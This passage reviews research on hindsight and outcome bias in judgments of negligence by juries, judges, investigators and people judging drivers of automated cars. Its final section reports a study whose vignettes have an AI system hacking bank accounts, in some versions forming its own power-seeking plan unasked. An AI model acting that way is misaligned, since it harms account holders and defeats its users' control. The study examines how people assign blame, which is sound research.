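In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer stopped two men in a car after a robbery. The driver reached into his coat, in what the officer described as a quick movement, and the officer shot him dead. In 1988 a majority of a federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

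Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that courts should admit and weigh outcomes more often than they do. An outcome is evidence if it is more likely on one side's account than on the other's. If an officer says a man moved as if drawing a gun, the absence of a gun counts somewhat against the officer's description, because an unarmed man is less likely to move that way. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the outcome on one account divided by its probability on the other. The further it is from one, the stronger the evidence.

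Wittlin imagines 200 decisions, half good and half bad. Three quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Of the 100 bad outcomes, 75 follow from bad decisions. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a decision was bad should therefore raise that to 75 percent after seeing it turn out badly.

The outcome can help a jury only with findings of fact, such as how fast a car was going or what a driver could see, and not with deciding how much risk is acceptable. In Wittlin's example, a father who manages his children's savings bets half of the money on black at roulette. His chance of losing is 52.6 percent whether or not he wins, so the result has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent. Wittlin therefore considers outcome bias inappropriate whenever a jury has to judge conduct from the perspective of someone who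 doesn't yet know the outcome.

Some outcomes are stronger evidence of fault than others. If an adviser promises a safe investment and it loses 2 percent of its value, the loss is weak evidence of mismanagement. A 99 percent loss is much stronger evidence. But a worse outcome is not always better evidence. A sponge left in a patient's abdomen is better evidence of negligence than a fatal heart attack after surgery, because careful surgeons hardly ever leave sponges behind, while their patients sometimes have heart attacks.

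Courts already accept this reasoning under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only when someone is negligent. They have applied it to surgical sponges left inside patients, escaped livestock and cars that run off an empty road. The inference is weaker in Joel's case, though it resembles the last of these. When an ordinary car leaves the road, the driver is the obvious explanation, but Joel's software was steering, and it can lose a lane marking even while the driver is watching.

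Wittlin argues that an injury is evidence of negligence even though every defendant in a negligence case has caused one, because it separates the defendants from everyone who was never sued. Few of the drivers who change lanes on a given day are negligent, but a much larger share of those who hit another car while doing so are. Some scholars, including the judge Richard Posner, want jurors to begin with even odds as a matter of fairness. Wittlin would have them begin with the rate of carelessness in the whole population and then adjust for the injury. A juror who begins by assuming that people who get sued are usually at fault, and then also holds the injury against the defendant, counts the injury twice.

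### What a crash reveals about attention

After an accident, people often dispute whether the supervisor of an automated system was paying attention. Suppose 10 percent of supervisors are inattentive, and over some period 6 percent of the inattentive supervisors have a crash, compared with 2 percent of the others.

| | Supervisors | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 100 | 6 |
| Attentive | 900 | 18 |
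| Total | 1,000 | 24 |

Six of the 24 supervisors who crashed were inattentive, so a crash raises the probability of inattention from 10 percent to 25 percent. The increase is large and justified, but 25 percent is still well below an even chance, and a civil court normally requires more than an even chance. A juror might reason that because inattention triples the risk of a crash, this supervisor was probably inattentive. That reasoning ignores how many more attentive supervisors there are.

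With different numbers, an accident can be nearly conclusive evidence of negligence. In *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, a draft paper in law and economics, Pelled considers an oil refinery that has a 0.1 percent chance of exploding if the company takes proper precautions and a 20 percent chance if it does not. The other evidence at trial makes it 90 percent likely that the company was careful. After an explosion, the probability that it was negligent is 96 percent. The prior suspicion is 10 percent, the same as for the supervisors, but carelessness makes an explosion 200 times as likely, while inattention made a crash only three times as likely.

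A crash is stronger evidence that the supervisor was inattentive when attention is more likely to prevent crashes. If a system fails so abruptly that even a watchful person can seldom recover, attentive and inattentive supervisors will crash at similar rates, so a crash is almost no evidence of inattention. Anyone who concludes from a crash that the supervisor was probably inattentive has to believe that watching would very likely have prevented it, and hindsight bias can affect that belief.

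Pelled also separates whether an inference is rational from whether courts should make it. Suppose a speed camera clocks one car at 66 miles an hour in a 65 zone, and an expert estimates from brake marks that a second car, which crashed, was also doing 66. Both methods are equally accurate, and both can err. Since speed makes crashes harder to avoid, the second driver was more likely to have been speeding. But if courts reason this way, drivers can expect a court to tend to overestimate their speed after a crash. In Pelled's model, where precautions do little to reduce accidents, uncertainty about what a court will find already leads people to take more care than is worthwhile, and this inference leads them to take even more. Where precautions are very effective, people tend to take too little care because they may escape liability, and the inference helps correct that. The inference can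 therefore be bad policy even though it is mathematically sound, particularly where care makes little difference.

In the supervisor example, a gaze record would make the crash irrelevant as evidence of inattention. If a camera shows that the supervisor was watching the road throughout, the probability of inattention is zero, and a crash cannot raise it. If the camera shows that they were looking at a phone, the crash adds nothing. Wittlin illustrates the general point with a witness who says that the red car ran the stop sign. The testimony may be valuable on its own, but it adds very little once there is a video. Letting the outcome count until better evidence is available has a practical benefit, since a defendant who has that evidence will want to produce it.

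### Tests that fix what the decision maker knew

In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Gerken (2024) defends the psychologists against Hedden. He reduces Hedden's case to two principles and argues that researchers often already recognise these principles, use them in their explanations, and consider them when designing and interpreting studies. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases.

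The record largely supports Gerken's reply as a defence of the psychologists, but less so as a defence of the lawyers who cite them. Fischhoff's 1975 paper included the judge who properly learned from a fifth colonial war, and Baron and Hershey gave participants all the decision maker's information to block the inference that Hedden defends. Sanchirico also found that psychologists acknowledged the rational use of outcomes, but he could find only two references to it in the large legal literature on hindsight bias, both in footnotes.

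Such designs can still fail, as Baron and Hershey conceded about their own. Sanchirico points out that a physician has also examined the patient and gone to medical school. He has a similar doubt about the drawbridge experiment. The city had built the bridge and run it for months, so students might reasonably have assumed that it knew more than the witnesses said about what could get stuck underneath.

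This objection does not apply to the roulette gambles, and participants still rated the same bet lower when it lost. But in an experiment that Wittlin cites, Mark Kelman and colleagues found that when people could easily calculate the probability of an event, learning that it had happened did not change how probable they thought it had been. These results are compatible if they concern different biases. Fixing the probability seems to remove hindsight bias, as one would expect from Hedden's account, because there is nothing left to be unsure about. It does not remove outcome bias, which his arguments do not defend.

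Fischhoff's experiments are harder to classify because the students did not know that he had assigned the endings at random. The endings carried no information about the war or about what other students had written, so students who relied on them were misled. But a student who trusted the experimenter and believed that the Gurkas had won had Hedden's reasons for thinking that the account pointed to that outcome and that other readers would have noticed. The experiments therefore do not show that the whole shift was unreasonable for someone in the students' position.

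The study behind the therapist example is similarly ambiguous. According to Wittlin, Susan and Gary LaBine found that 24 percent of people judged the therapist negligent when the patient became violent, 9 percent when they heard no outcome, and 6 percent when there was no violence. Violence moved the verdicts much more than its absence did, which resembles the lane-keeping example, where a failure raised the estimate by 3.7 points and a success lowered it by 0.2. A psychologist could also explain this pattern by saying that people look for an explanation when the ending is violent but not when it is uneventful. Nobody can say how large the gap should have been without knowing how much participants thought the therapist had seen. Kneer and Skoczeń's side-by-side test does not settle such questions either, because the updating that Nobes and colleagues describe would produce the same result.

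### Where the two camps still differ

The two sides disagree about how much an outcome should change how we judge an operator, and about whether the record already contains what we could learn from the outcome. Few people on either side think that outcomes are always irrelevant or that every change in judgment is justified.

The drawbridge case shows how hard it can be to decide how much weight an outcome deserves as evidence. Adding the flood to the river's record of five dangerous years in 60 makes it six in 61, or 9.8 percent, which is still below the 10 percent at which an operator was worth paying for. By that count, one flood adds very little evidence. But the students had also heard two inspectors disagree about how often boats broke loose, and a barge jammed under the bridge is some evidence for the retired inspector's more worrying account. The city had heard him too, so by Hedden's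 reasoning a juror may conclude that his warning deserved more weight than it seemed to at the hearing. Kamin and Rachlinski could control what the witnesses said, but not how credible each of them was.

Better records narrow the dispute but don't always settle it. Suppose the gaze camera in the supervisor example is right 95 percent of the time, its mistakes are unrelated to crashes, and it shows the supervisor watching the road. Before anyone considers the crash, the probability of inattention is about 0.6 percent, and the crash raises it to about 1.7 percent. A juror who sees that recording, hears about the crash and decides the supervisor probably wasn't paying attention cannot defend the verdict as an inference from the outcome.

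## Whether judges and investigators are less affected than lay people

The dispute over how much an outcome should count would matter less in practice if judges and investigators could disregard the outcome. Most of the experiments described so far used students and online volunteers. Judges and investigators might do better because they have training, experience of similar cases and a duty to be fair. The evidence is mixed, and how well they do seems to depend largely on what they have to decide.

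### Judges deciding negligence

In *When Being Wise After the Event Results in Injustice*, Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal case and asked whether the defendant had been negligent. They recruited the judges at training courses and randomly assigned them to read the case with or without the harm that followed. The judges were fairly new to the job, with an average age of 31 and one to eight years of trial experience.

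Judges who knew about the harm rated it as significantly more foreseeable, and more of them found the defendant negligent. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Palo Alto University's summary of the study, reports that the higher foreseeability ratings accounted for the effect on the verdicts. Like Kneer and Skoczeń's mediation analysis, this result cannot show which judgment came first.

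One result fits less well with this pattern. Before describing any particular outcome, Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked judges how foreseeable it was that some harm would occur, and the answers of those who knew the outcome did not differ significantly from the answers of those who didn't. They suggest that judges who knew the outcome had it in mind, while the others had to guess what kind of harm the question meant. That may be right, but they also write that in many legal systems the test is whether the defendant could have foreseen endangering others. A question about harm in general seems closer to that test than a question about one detailed sequence of events.

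If the groups were equal in size, each had 42 judges. An experiment that small can reliably detect only a fairly large effect (a *d* of about 0.6). It provides good evidence that knowing the outcome can affect judges' decisions about negligence, but a poor estimate of how large that effect is.

### An appeal and a falling barrel

Rachlinski, who had worked on the drawbridge study, surveyed American federal judges with Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich in 2001. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) describes the case they used to test for hindsight bias. A prisoner sued over negligent medical treatment, although a court had already dismissed similar claims from him. The trial court dismissed the new suit and, as a sanction, ordered him to get a chief judge's permission before filing another. He appealed.

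Each of 165 judges read one of three appeal results: the court had upheld the sanction, cancelled it, or sent the case back for a milder one. The judges then chose which result had been most likely on the facts.

| Result the judges read | Chose "upheld" | Chose "cancelled" | Chose "milder sanction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld (54 judges) | 81.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Cancelled (54 judges) | 27.8% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
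| Milder sanction (57 judges) | 40.4% | 21.1% | 38.6% |

The shares of judges who chose the result they had read add up to 172 percent, compared with about 100 percent if the result had made no difference.

The effect is large, but Hedden's defence of hindsight is unusually strong here. An appeal court's ruling is good evidence of what the law supports, much better than a Gurka victory is of what a short account of a war supports. A judge who thought the sanction lawful has a reason to reconsider on hearing that a higher court cancelled it. The judges also had to predict a ruling, which is quite different from deciding whether anybody was careless.

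Another question in the survey is closer to an accident case. A barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel has a 90 percent chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one has a 1 percent chance. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 carelessly secured ones and 999 properly secured ones will break loose, so the chance that carelessness caused this accident is 90 in 1,089, or 8.3 percent. About 40 percent of the judges correctly chose the range from 0 to 25 percent, and about as many chose the range above 75 percent.

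Guthrie and colleagues note that fewer than 20 percent of doctors solved a nearly identical medical problem, so the judges did comparatively well. Their result is still a problem for anyone who wants courts to treat outcomes as evidence. The accident is evidence against the warehouse, since it raises the probability of carelessness from 0.1 to 8.3 percent. But many of the judges seem to have mistaken the 90 percent chance of an accident given carelessness for the chance of carelessness given an accident.

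### Rulings that did not change

Knowing the outcome had little effect on judges in a hypothetical case about a police search. An officer outside a rock concert sees a nervous, well-dressed man fiddle with something in the boot of a BMW. Later the officer goes to close one of the car's windows and smells what he believes to be burnt methamphetamine. Some judges were asked for a warrant to search the boot. Others read that the officer had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that day, and had to decide whether to admit this evidence. Both decisions depend on whether the officer had probable cause, meaning adequate grounds for a search. Guthrie and colleagues report that 23.9 percent of the judges asked for a warrant found probable cause, compared with 27.7 percent of those who knew about the drugs and the gun, a difference that was not statistically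 significant.

*Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011), a larger follow-up, reports three experiments with 900 state and federal judges. Again the judges ruled much the same way with and without hindsight, even though knowing what the police had found seemed to bias their estimates of what a search was likely to turn up.

The likely explanation is that the judges did not base their rulings on those estimates. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a review of research on judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) conclude that judges decide probable cause from case law rather than from probability. American courts have developed detailed rules about searches, and a judge can compare the smell and the beer cans with earlier cases.

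A judge deciding negligence has less protection, because foreseeability is part of the legal test. If a statute said that any driver who looks away for more than two seconds is careless, a judge could apply it to Joel's three seconds without estimating anything, and would have to treat Mara the same way. Under the ordinary standard, the judge has to estimate how likely a crash seemed beforehand, which is the kind of estimate that hindsight distorted in the search cases.

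Rachlinski and Wistrich report that judges have trouble ignoring later events, except when ruling on probable cause. In one experiment they cite, judges hearing a product liability case took account of safety improvements the manufacturer made after the accident, even when told that this evidence was inadmissible. A software update issued after a crash could similarly influence how a judge sees the original software.

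In other research, Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi found in 1998 that hindsight affected judges less than mock jurors. In 1999, Viscusi also found little hindsight bias among judges at a conference on law and economics, though judges who attend such a conference may be unusually comfortable with Hand's way of weighing risks.

Researchers also disagree about why judges might resist hindsight bias. Guthrie and colleagues regard the bias as mainly a product of intuition, which careful thought can override. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue almost the opposite, that the bias comes from the effort to work out what caused the outcome and does not appear when people lack the mental capacity to do so. If so, a conscientious judge who studies the file for longer may become more convinced that the accident was foreseeable, unless they spend some of that time imagining how events could have turned out differently.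 The search experiments don't settle the disagreement, because a judge comparing precedents is deliberating, but not about what caused the outcome.

### Specialists in failed companies

Accident investigators are specialists, unlike the many judges who hear all kinds of cases. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) tested specialists in failed or struggling companies, mostly insolvency lawyers and practitioners. The 727 participants in their first study were members of a European professional association and had an average of 21 years' experience. About 87 percent said they investigated or decided directors' liability in their work, but only 49 participants were judges.

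Strohmaier and colleagues had participants read about a new chief executive's risky plan to rescue a company. Half also read that the company went bankrupt and that its employees lost their jobs. This half was asked to ignore the bankruptcy and estimate how likely it had been when the executive presented the plan. After excluding people who had read too quickly, the researchers found an average estimate of 52.1 percent with hindsight and 48.5 percent without it (*d* = 0.20). This effect is about half the average in the meta-analyses. The researchers warn that the question format may explain the small effect, since most earlier studies had participants divide 100 percent among several outcomes. Their study also had no lay group for comparison.

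The bankruptcy had a much larger effect on how participants rated the plan itself. On an 11-point scale where higher numbers are worse, the average rating was 6.19 with hindsight and 4.83 without (*d* of about 0.66). For the executive's legal responsibility, *d* was about 0.42.

The bankruptcy led these specialists to rate the plan as much worse, but their estimates of its risk rose by only four points. This looks more like outcome bias than like learning. The specialists knew the plan only from a 400-word description, so they might have treated the bankruptcy as evidence about it. But if they had learned from it that the plan was much riskier than it sounded, their risk estimates should have risen more. The comparison is rough, since a plan can have faults other than its risk of bankruptcy.

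Strohmaier and colleagues also found that the outcome affected ratings of the plan almost twice as much among participants with a strong belief in free will as among those with a weak one. They suspect that a wish to blame and punish contributes to this bias, as Alicke has argued about lay people. A second study, with 1,002 professionals from around the world, again found that hindsight made the bankruptcy seem more foreseeable and the executive's actions seem worse.

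### Patient-safety experts

*Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing people who investigate accidents. The researchers wrote three stories based on real hospital incidents: a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose. Each story came with the findings of an investigation, including the factors that had contributed to the incident. Only the harm to the patient varied, from little or none to severe harm or death. Each participant read all three stories once, with a different level of harm in each.

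The 212 participants included 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts. Thirty of the experts were clinicians, who had to have safety training, a job involving safety or investigations, and experience of at least ten investigations. The other 11 were researchers and others who worked on safety from outside clinical practice.

Participants rated how responsible the staff were for causing the incident, how avoidable it was and how important it was to investigate, each from 1 to 5. They also picked up to five recommendations from a list of eight that included two punitive ones. The lower half of the table gives the share of each group that chose a punitive recommendation.

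| | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Public choosing punishment | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Healthcare staff choosing punishment | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Experts choosing punishment | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

The effect of harm on responsibility is statistically reliable but small, about a quarter of a point between little harm and death. Having been the victim of a safety incident, or having a close relative who was, made twice as much difference. The effect of harm is hard to defend as an inference about what staff had done, because participants already had the investigation's findings. They were also asked about responsibility for causing the incident, and the incident was the same in every version.

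Judgments of avoidability hardly changed. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight may have made all the incidents look avoidable, since every participant knew that something had gone wrong. They could not test this because nobody judged the risk before an incident.

The largest effect was on the decision whether to investigate. A hospital could learn the same lessons from a wrong dose whether or not it killed the patient. If hospitals mostly investigate deaths, their investigators will mostly see conduct that ended badly and will rarely see the same conduct when it ended well. Lea and colleagues also argue that small effects can add up, both within an investigation, from the decision to open it to the choice of recommendations, and across the two to three million incidents reported in England.

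The study concludes that the outcome affected experts less than other people, but the evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Experts did hold staff less responsible, with averages of 2.82 for clinical experts and 2.66 for other experts, compared with 3.39 for healthcare staff and 3.67 for the public. But those averages cover all three outcomes, so they show that experts were more lenient overall, not that the outcome affected them less. Between little harm and death, the share supporting punishment rose by about 10 percentage points among experts and 9 among the public. The experts' rise amounts to only four people, from six to ten, so it is weak evidence either way.

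Lea and colleagues recruited all participants through adverts on Twitter, and 78 percent were women. Experts who follow patient safety on social media may have heard more than most investigators about the dangers of blaming individuals. The study was too small to detect differences between the groups reliably. Participants also answered alone, while a team may carry out a serious investigation.

### Doctors reviewing other doctors' cases

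In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) observed doctors' views changing in focus groups in north-west England and north Wales. The doctors discussed a psychiatric case taken from a published homicide investigation. Halfway through, the facilitators revealed one of three outcomes: the patient had killed himself, had killed someone else, or had neither suffered nor caused harm.

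In preliminary results from ten doctors, learning the outcome did not change the treatment plan they favoured, but it did change how they saw the case, and they built stories to explain the outcome. After hearing of a homicide, they picked out passages about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. After hearing of a suicide, they talked about having been too sensitive to that risk. Those who heard that nothing bad had happened thought far better of the original plan. Fischhoff's students also found different facts relevant depending on who they thought had won the war. Ten doctors are too few to measure an effect, but the discussions suggest that a reviewer can keep the same view of what should have been done and still write a very different account of the warning signs.

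Good care may protect a clinician from outcome bias. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports an experiment with 191 clinicians, mostly emergency physicians, two thirds of whom had at least ten years' experience. They rated the same care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was the case of a patient with a headache, whose care the researchers had designed to be excellent. This fits what Nobes and colleagues found with lay people in the case of the unarmed householder.

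### Aviation investigators

These experiments concern courts, insolvency and medicine, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to people who investigate crashes. Abbott and Bramble, human-factors specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration and the NTSB, warn investigators in their slides *Cognitive Biases and Other Challenges in Going Beyond Human Error* that hindsight bias is hard to overcome even for people who know about it. They list remarks that should make an investigator suspicious, such as "They should have seen that coming a mile away". Their warning is based on professional experience, and they don't measure how often investigators think this way or how much it changes their findings.

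Air crash investigators have some advantages over the participants in these studies. They have flight recorders, so they need to infer less from the outcome, and they can compare an accident with ordinary flights. Abbott and Bramble do this for a Continental Airlines accident at Denver. Out of 940,000 airline flights, about one in 15,200 met a crosswind of more than 30 knots just after take-off. An investigator can use that figure to judge how unusual such a wind is without relying on how the flight ended.

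### What expertise appears to change

Expertise seems to change people's baseline judgments. The safety experts held staff less responsible than the public did and chose recommendations more likely to fix the system. Legal training gives judges rules to apply, and when those rules are detailed enough, a judge's distorted estimate may not affect the ruling.

There is much less evidence that expertise stops the outcome from changing the estimate. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that judges do not seem to improve with experience or specialisation, and Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis agrees. The bias appeared both in German judges with a few years on the bench and in insolvency specialists with two decades of practice. A panel of safety experts might therefore judge Joel less harshly than a jury would but still think worse of him than of Mara.

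## Whether supervisors of automation and AI are judged too harshly

Joel was supervising a machine, unlike the people judged in most of those experiments. People might excuse him because the software failed first, or blame him more because watching it was his only task.

Whether people judge supervisors too harshly depends on the comparison. They might blame a supervisor more than the machine for the same mistake, blame him for something he had no real chance of preventing, or blame him more after a crash than they would if the same lapse had done no harm. Only this last difference is an outcome effect, and an experiment can measure it only if some participants read about a crash and others do not. In most experiments on automation, every story ends badly, so the results show whom people blame but not how much of that blame comes from hindsight.

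### Failed takeovers

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, had 250 licensed drivers read about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's partially automated car drives for a long time without trouble, then meets a situation it cannot handle and signals Robyn to take over at once. Robyn fails to take over, and the car crashes.

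Each participant read one of five versions. In one, Robyn pays full attention to the car and the road. In the others, Robyn is looking for a podcast, reading news articles, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. The distractions differ in how long they last and in whether Robyn chose them. Participants rated how aware Robyn was of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were, on 100-point scales. Twelve people failed the attention checks, which left 238.

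Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but this made no detectable difference to how responsible they held Robyn. In the statistical model, responsibility was about 65 points lower for the car than for Robyn, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Distraction raised Robyn's share by an estimated 10 points, although the 99 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to more than 20. Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction and how long it lasted made no detectable difference. The test of length may have been weak, however, because the published summary describes even the long daydream as lasting "a few seconds".

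Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and even trained pilots struggle to do it. If using the automation has made a driver less able to step in, some of the responsibility should pass to its designers.

The distracted versions support this argument less than they seem to, because someone can believe that reading the news left Robyn unable to act and still blame Robyn for that, as most people would blame a drunk driver. A wandering mind is harder to treat as a choice, but participants gave much the same reasons for blaming it. The attentive version is stronger evidence. Robyn was doing what the car's manufacturer requires, yet participants did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer. They may still have assumed that an attentive driver who fails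 to take over must have been slow or clumsy. Nobes and Martin found that people were similarly ready to assume carelessness in the story about the pile of leaves.

Many participants wrote that by using such a car, Robyn had agreed to supervise it and should have known it could fail. The few who mentioned slow reactions or how easily people get distracted held Robyn less responsible. Nobody had told participants about the research on monitoring, and 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven with partial automation.

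"The driver should have known that it could fail" is true of every driver who has read the manual. It means only that a failure was foreseeable at some time, not that a driver could have foreseen this failure on this bend. A person who infers the second claim from the first after a crash is making the mistake that hindsight encourages. Beckers and colleagues cannot say whether their participants did this, because every participant knew about the crash. They also had no group judging a driver who was steering by hand, so their results do not show that automation makes people judge drivers more harshly.

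### Shared control and sole control

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) compared humans and machines in the same role. In the study's stories, a car has a main driver and a second driver whose job is to monitor the first and intervene after an error. Either can be a human or a machine. Someone dies in every version, including the few in which the drivers must choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

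In some stories, only the second driver makes a mistake, by swerving off a safe course into the pedestrian. Participants blamed that driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver fails to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver fails to intervene, as happened in Joel's crash and in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. When both drivers failed, participants rated the human as more blameworthy and more causally responsible than the machine.

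In the first of five studies, with 786 participants, the gap averaged 17 points out of 100 because participants were lenient towards the machine. A machine that drove under another machine's supervision got an average rating of 68, while one that behaved identically under a human's supervision got 57. Awad and Levine therefore worry more about juries being too lenient with manufacturers than about unfairness to drivers, and suggest that governments may need to set safety standards.

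People did not consistently blame the supervisor more than the main driver. In one study, they assigned the second driver about 7 points less blame. So people seem to hold a human responsible for sharing control with a machine, largely regardless of whether the human was steering or watching.

The size of the gap varied a great deal between studies.

| Study | Participants | How much more the human was blamed (points out of 100) |
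|---|---|---|
| Short stories, all two-driver cars | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short stories, repeated | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between one death and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| News articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The largest study, whose sample was also the closest to a jury pool, found the smallest gap. Americans probably blame a human somewhat more than a machine when both fail, but a difference of 2.6 points would seldom decide a case.

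Some evidence seems to conflict with the view that supervisors of automation are judged too harshly. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes that led to crashes. Each participant read several stories in which the driver was either always a human or always an automated vehicle. One study had 198 participants and another had 317. In the experiments in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, people likewise judged human drivers more leniently than autonomous vehicles in road-accident dilemmas.

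These findings are compatible, because nobody supervises the vehicles in Franklin and colleagues' stories, so there is no human to take part of the blame. In Awad and Levine's study, a fully automated car that killed a pedestrian got an average rating of 76, while a car that made the same mistake with a human supervising got 60. A manufacturer that keeps a person in the driver's seat may therefore face less blame for the same software, even if that person can do little to prevent a crash.

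Franklin and colleagues also varied how difficult the situation was. In the second study, average blame was about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. People do make allowances for difficulty, but they made none for Robyn, and it is unclear why. Perhaps people excuse a driver for a hard road but regard lost attention as the driver's own doing. A human-factors researcher would reply that watching a reliable machine for hours is itself a hard situation. If participants in a new experiment were told this and still blamed Robyn as much, ignorance would be a less likely explanation for their verdict.

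A stricter test of harshness compares people's ratings of an operator's responsibility with the operator's calculated contribution to the outcome. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) does this for a case where the automation dictates everything the operator does, so the operator's unique contribution is zero. Outside observers such as managers still attributed a good deal of responsibility to the operator, and people attributed more to another person than to themselves in the same position. The observers' ratings are clearly too high as judgments of causation. But observers may have had the operator's formal duties in mind, and a person can be answerable for a task without having any influence over how it went.

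### A crash compared with an escape

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) varied whether stories about a driver ended in a collision. The driver approaches a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, comes from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant, either on or off, that gives advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

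When the assistant was on, the driver's average responsibility rating differed by only 3 points between the crash and the escape (*d* = 0.05). When it was off, people held the driver slightly less responsible for a crash than for avoiding one (*d* = 0.44). The assistant's own rating was 86 points higher for an escape than for a crash (*d* = 1.64), so people gave it credit for success but little blame for failure.

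This is weak evidence that a bad outcome does not make people harsher towards a driver with an AI assistant, because the same responsibility score could mean that people admired him for avoiding a crash or condemned him for causing one. Unlike Mara's and Joel's, the driver's conduct also differs between the two stories, since he avoids the other car in only one of them. Longin and colleagues also recruited the 388 people who read about a crash and the 358 who read about an escape in separate stages instead of assigning the outcome at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

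The comparison between having the assistant on and off is sounder, because that condition was assigned at random. After a crash, people held the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been on (*d* = 0.54). In a follow-up with 194 people and a warning device that did not use AI, the reduction was 17 points. Longin and colleagues treat this as no effect and conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. But their confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 6 to 29 points, so an ordinary warning device may also make people hold the driver less responsible.

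The table sets out what each of the driving studies can show about hindsight.

| Study | Who controls the car | What varied | Did the outcome vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues | Software, with a driver on watch | The driver's distraction | No, always a crash |
| Awad and Levine | Two drivers, each human or machine | Who erred, and in which role | No, always a death |
| Franklin and colleagues | A human alone or a machine alone | The driver and the difficulty | No, always a crash |
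| Longin and colleagues | A human with an assistant | Assistant on or off, crash or escape | Yes, but not at random |

A better experiment would randomly assign readers to Mara's story or Joel's and ask what the driver could have foreseen. Other readers would get the same two endings, but with a driver who was steering by hand and looked down for three seconds. If the death raised the ratings more for the supervised car than for the ordinary one, automation would have made the outcome effect worse. None of the four driving studies makes that comparison. Kneer and Skoczeń's study, in which a crash made people judge a speeding driver more negligent, remains a better guide than any of the four to how a death would affect judgments of Joel, although the speeding driver had no automation to supervise.

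### What a user could have foreseen

Supervisors increasingly watch software that does office work, where a failure may be a stolen password or a wrong payment. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about foreseeability in a scenario where an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. The versions differed in how much of this the user had asked for. About 50 people read each version and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

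| What the user did | User: foreseeability | User: blame | AI: foreseeability | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 81 | 87 | 52 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money | 42 | 50 | 69 | 74 |
| Set neither the goal nor the method | 41 | 49 | 69 | 73 |

The user's ratings for foreseeability and blame fall together, as they should under the law. But participants did not distinguish between a user who set the AI a goal and one whose AI developed its own plan to gain power. An average blame rating of 49 seems high for a user who never asked for such a plan. Opinions were probably divided, though. In an earlier run of the middle version, the standard deviation of the user's blame ratings was 35 points, so many ratings must have been far from the average.

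Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Average blame was 87 for a human who hacked accounts under instruction and 47 for an AI that did the same. This resembles Awad and Levine's finding that people are easier on the machine, but when the crime is deliberate, an obvious reason is that a human can refuse and people may doubt that an AI can.

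In a further version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and the user had told the AI to make money and left it unsupervised. The user's ratings were significantly lower than in the original story, even though leaving the AI unsupervised was an extra reason to criticise the user. Beckers and colleagues' experiment also listed the manufacturer among those who might be responsible, but the description of the crash did not attribute any specific fault to it. People may need to hear what a manufacturer did wrong before they blame the operator less. That would matter in Joel's trial, because the testing of the lane software is harder to describe than his glance at the floor.

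These judgments can also shift for poor reasons. In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user gave the same instruction as before, but the user's average foreseeability rating fell from 42 to 18. The number of components in an AI does not change what a person could foresee. A rating that shifts this easily is a poor measure of what anyone could have known, although some of the drop may be because the two groups of participants came from separate studies.

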